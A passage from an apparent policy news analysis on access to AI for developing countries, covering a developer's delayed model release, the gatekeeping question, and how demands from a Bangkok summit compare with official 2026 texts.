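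Chinese developers of open-weight models might gain from this, since their best models are only months behind the best American ones on sale. If American developers stop releasing new models and Chinese ones don't, countries that download open models could soon have the best AI available to the public. It would also lack whatever filters Anthropic is waiting for, which would be bad for the six response teams.

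Amodei's company is acting as a gatekeeper, because it alone decides who gets access to the model and when. His reasons may be entirely sound, and it would be absurd to release a dangerous model for the sake of fairness. The company could still lessen the objection by publishing its conditions for release and by giving hospitals, universities and security teams in developing countries early access on the same terms as American ones.

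### Which of Bangkok's demands appear in the official texts

Several ideas from AIFOD's panels have close relatives in what governments and UN bodies produced later in the year.

| Demand in Bangkok | Closest official counterpart in 2026 | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| AI that works in small languages (Joyremba, Sooful) | New Delhi's side commitment on language tests and the UN panel's November brief | Voluntary work and scientific advice |
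| Countries as creators of AI and not only consumers (AIFOD) | "Capacity, not access alone" in the Dialogue's summary | Nothing, as the chairs wrote it themselves |
| Shared regional research facilities (Black) | Regional GPU pools, proposed in Bridgetown | Nothing until someone pays |
| Open-source tools (the data panel) | A mention in the New Delhi declaration, "where appropriate" | Nothing |
| Being able to leave a supplier (Loefstrand) | Mottley's kill switch | Nothing, as it is one leader's view |
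| Negotiating with suppliers as a group (Black) | None found | – |
| Keeping the income from AI in the country (Nandi) | None found | – |

Most of these ideas are older than the Bangkok summit, so the resemblance doesn't mean that governments took them from it. Guterres warned in his July 2025 financing report that countries without AI capacity risked becoming "merely consumers" of technology from elsewhere or suppliers of resources for it. The General Assembly had also created the panel and the Dialogue before the summit. People who work on AI in developing countries attend many of the same events and have been making these arguments for years.

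The two demands without a counterpart would cost AI companies the most. A shared pool of chips gives Nvidia another customer, but 40 countries bargaining together would push prices down. The United States seems very unlikely to endorse a declaration in favour of joint bargaining, though governments could do it without a US signature.

Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of DR Congo, and Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, came closest to addressing the question of income in September, when both linked AI to their countries' minerals. Tshepo Machethe had compared data to raw materials in his Bangkok keynote, but DR Congo has actual raw materials, including cobalt that goes into batteries. Lamola wants Africa to process more of its minerals at home, which could bring in money from the AI boom even if South Africa never trains a large model.
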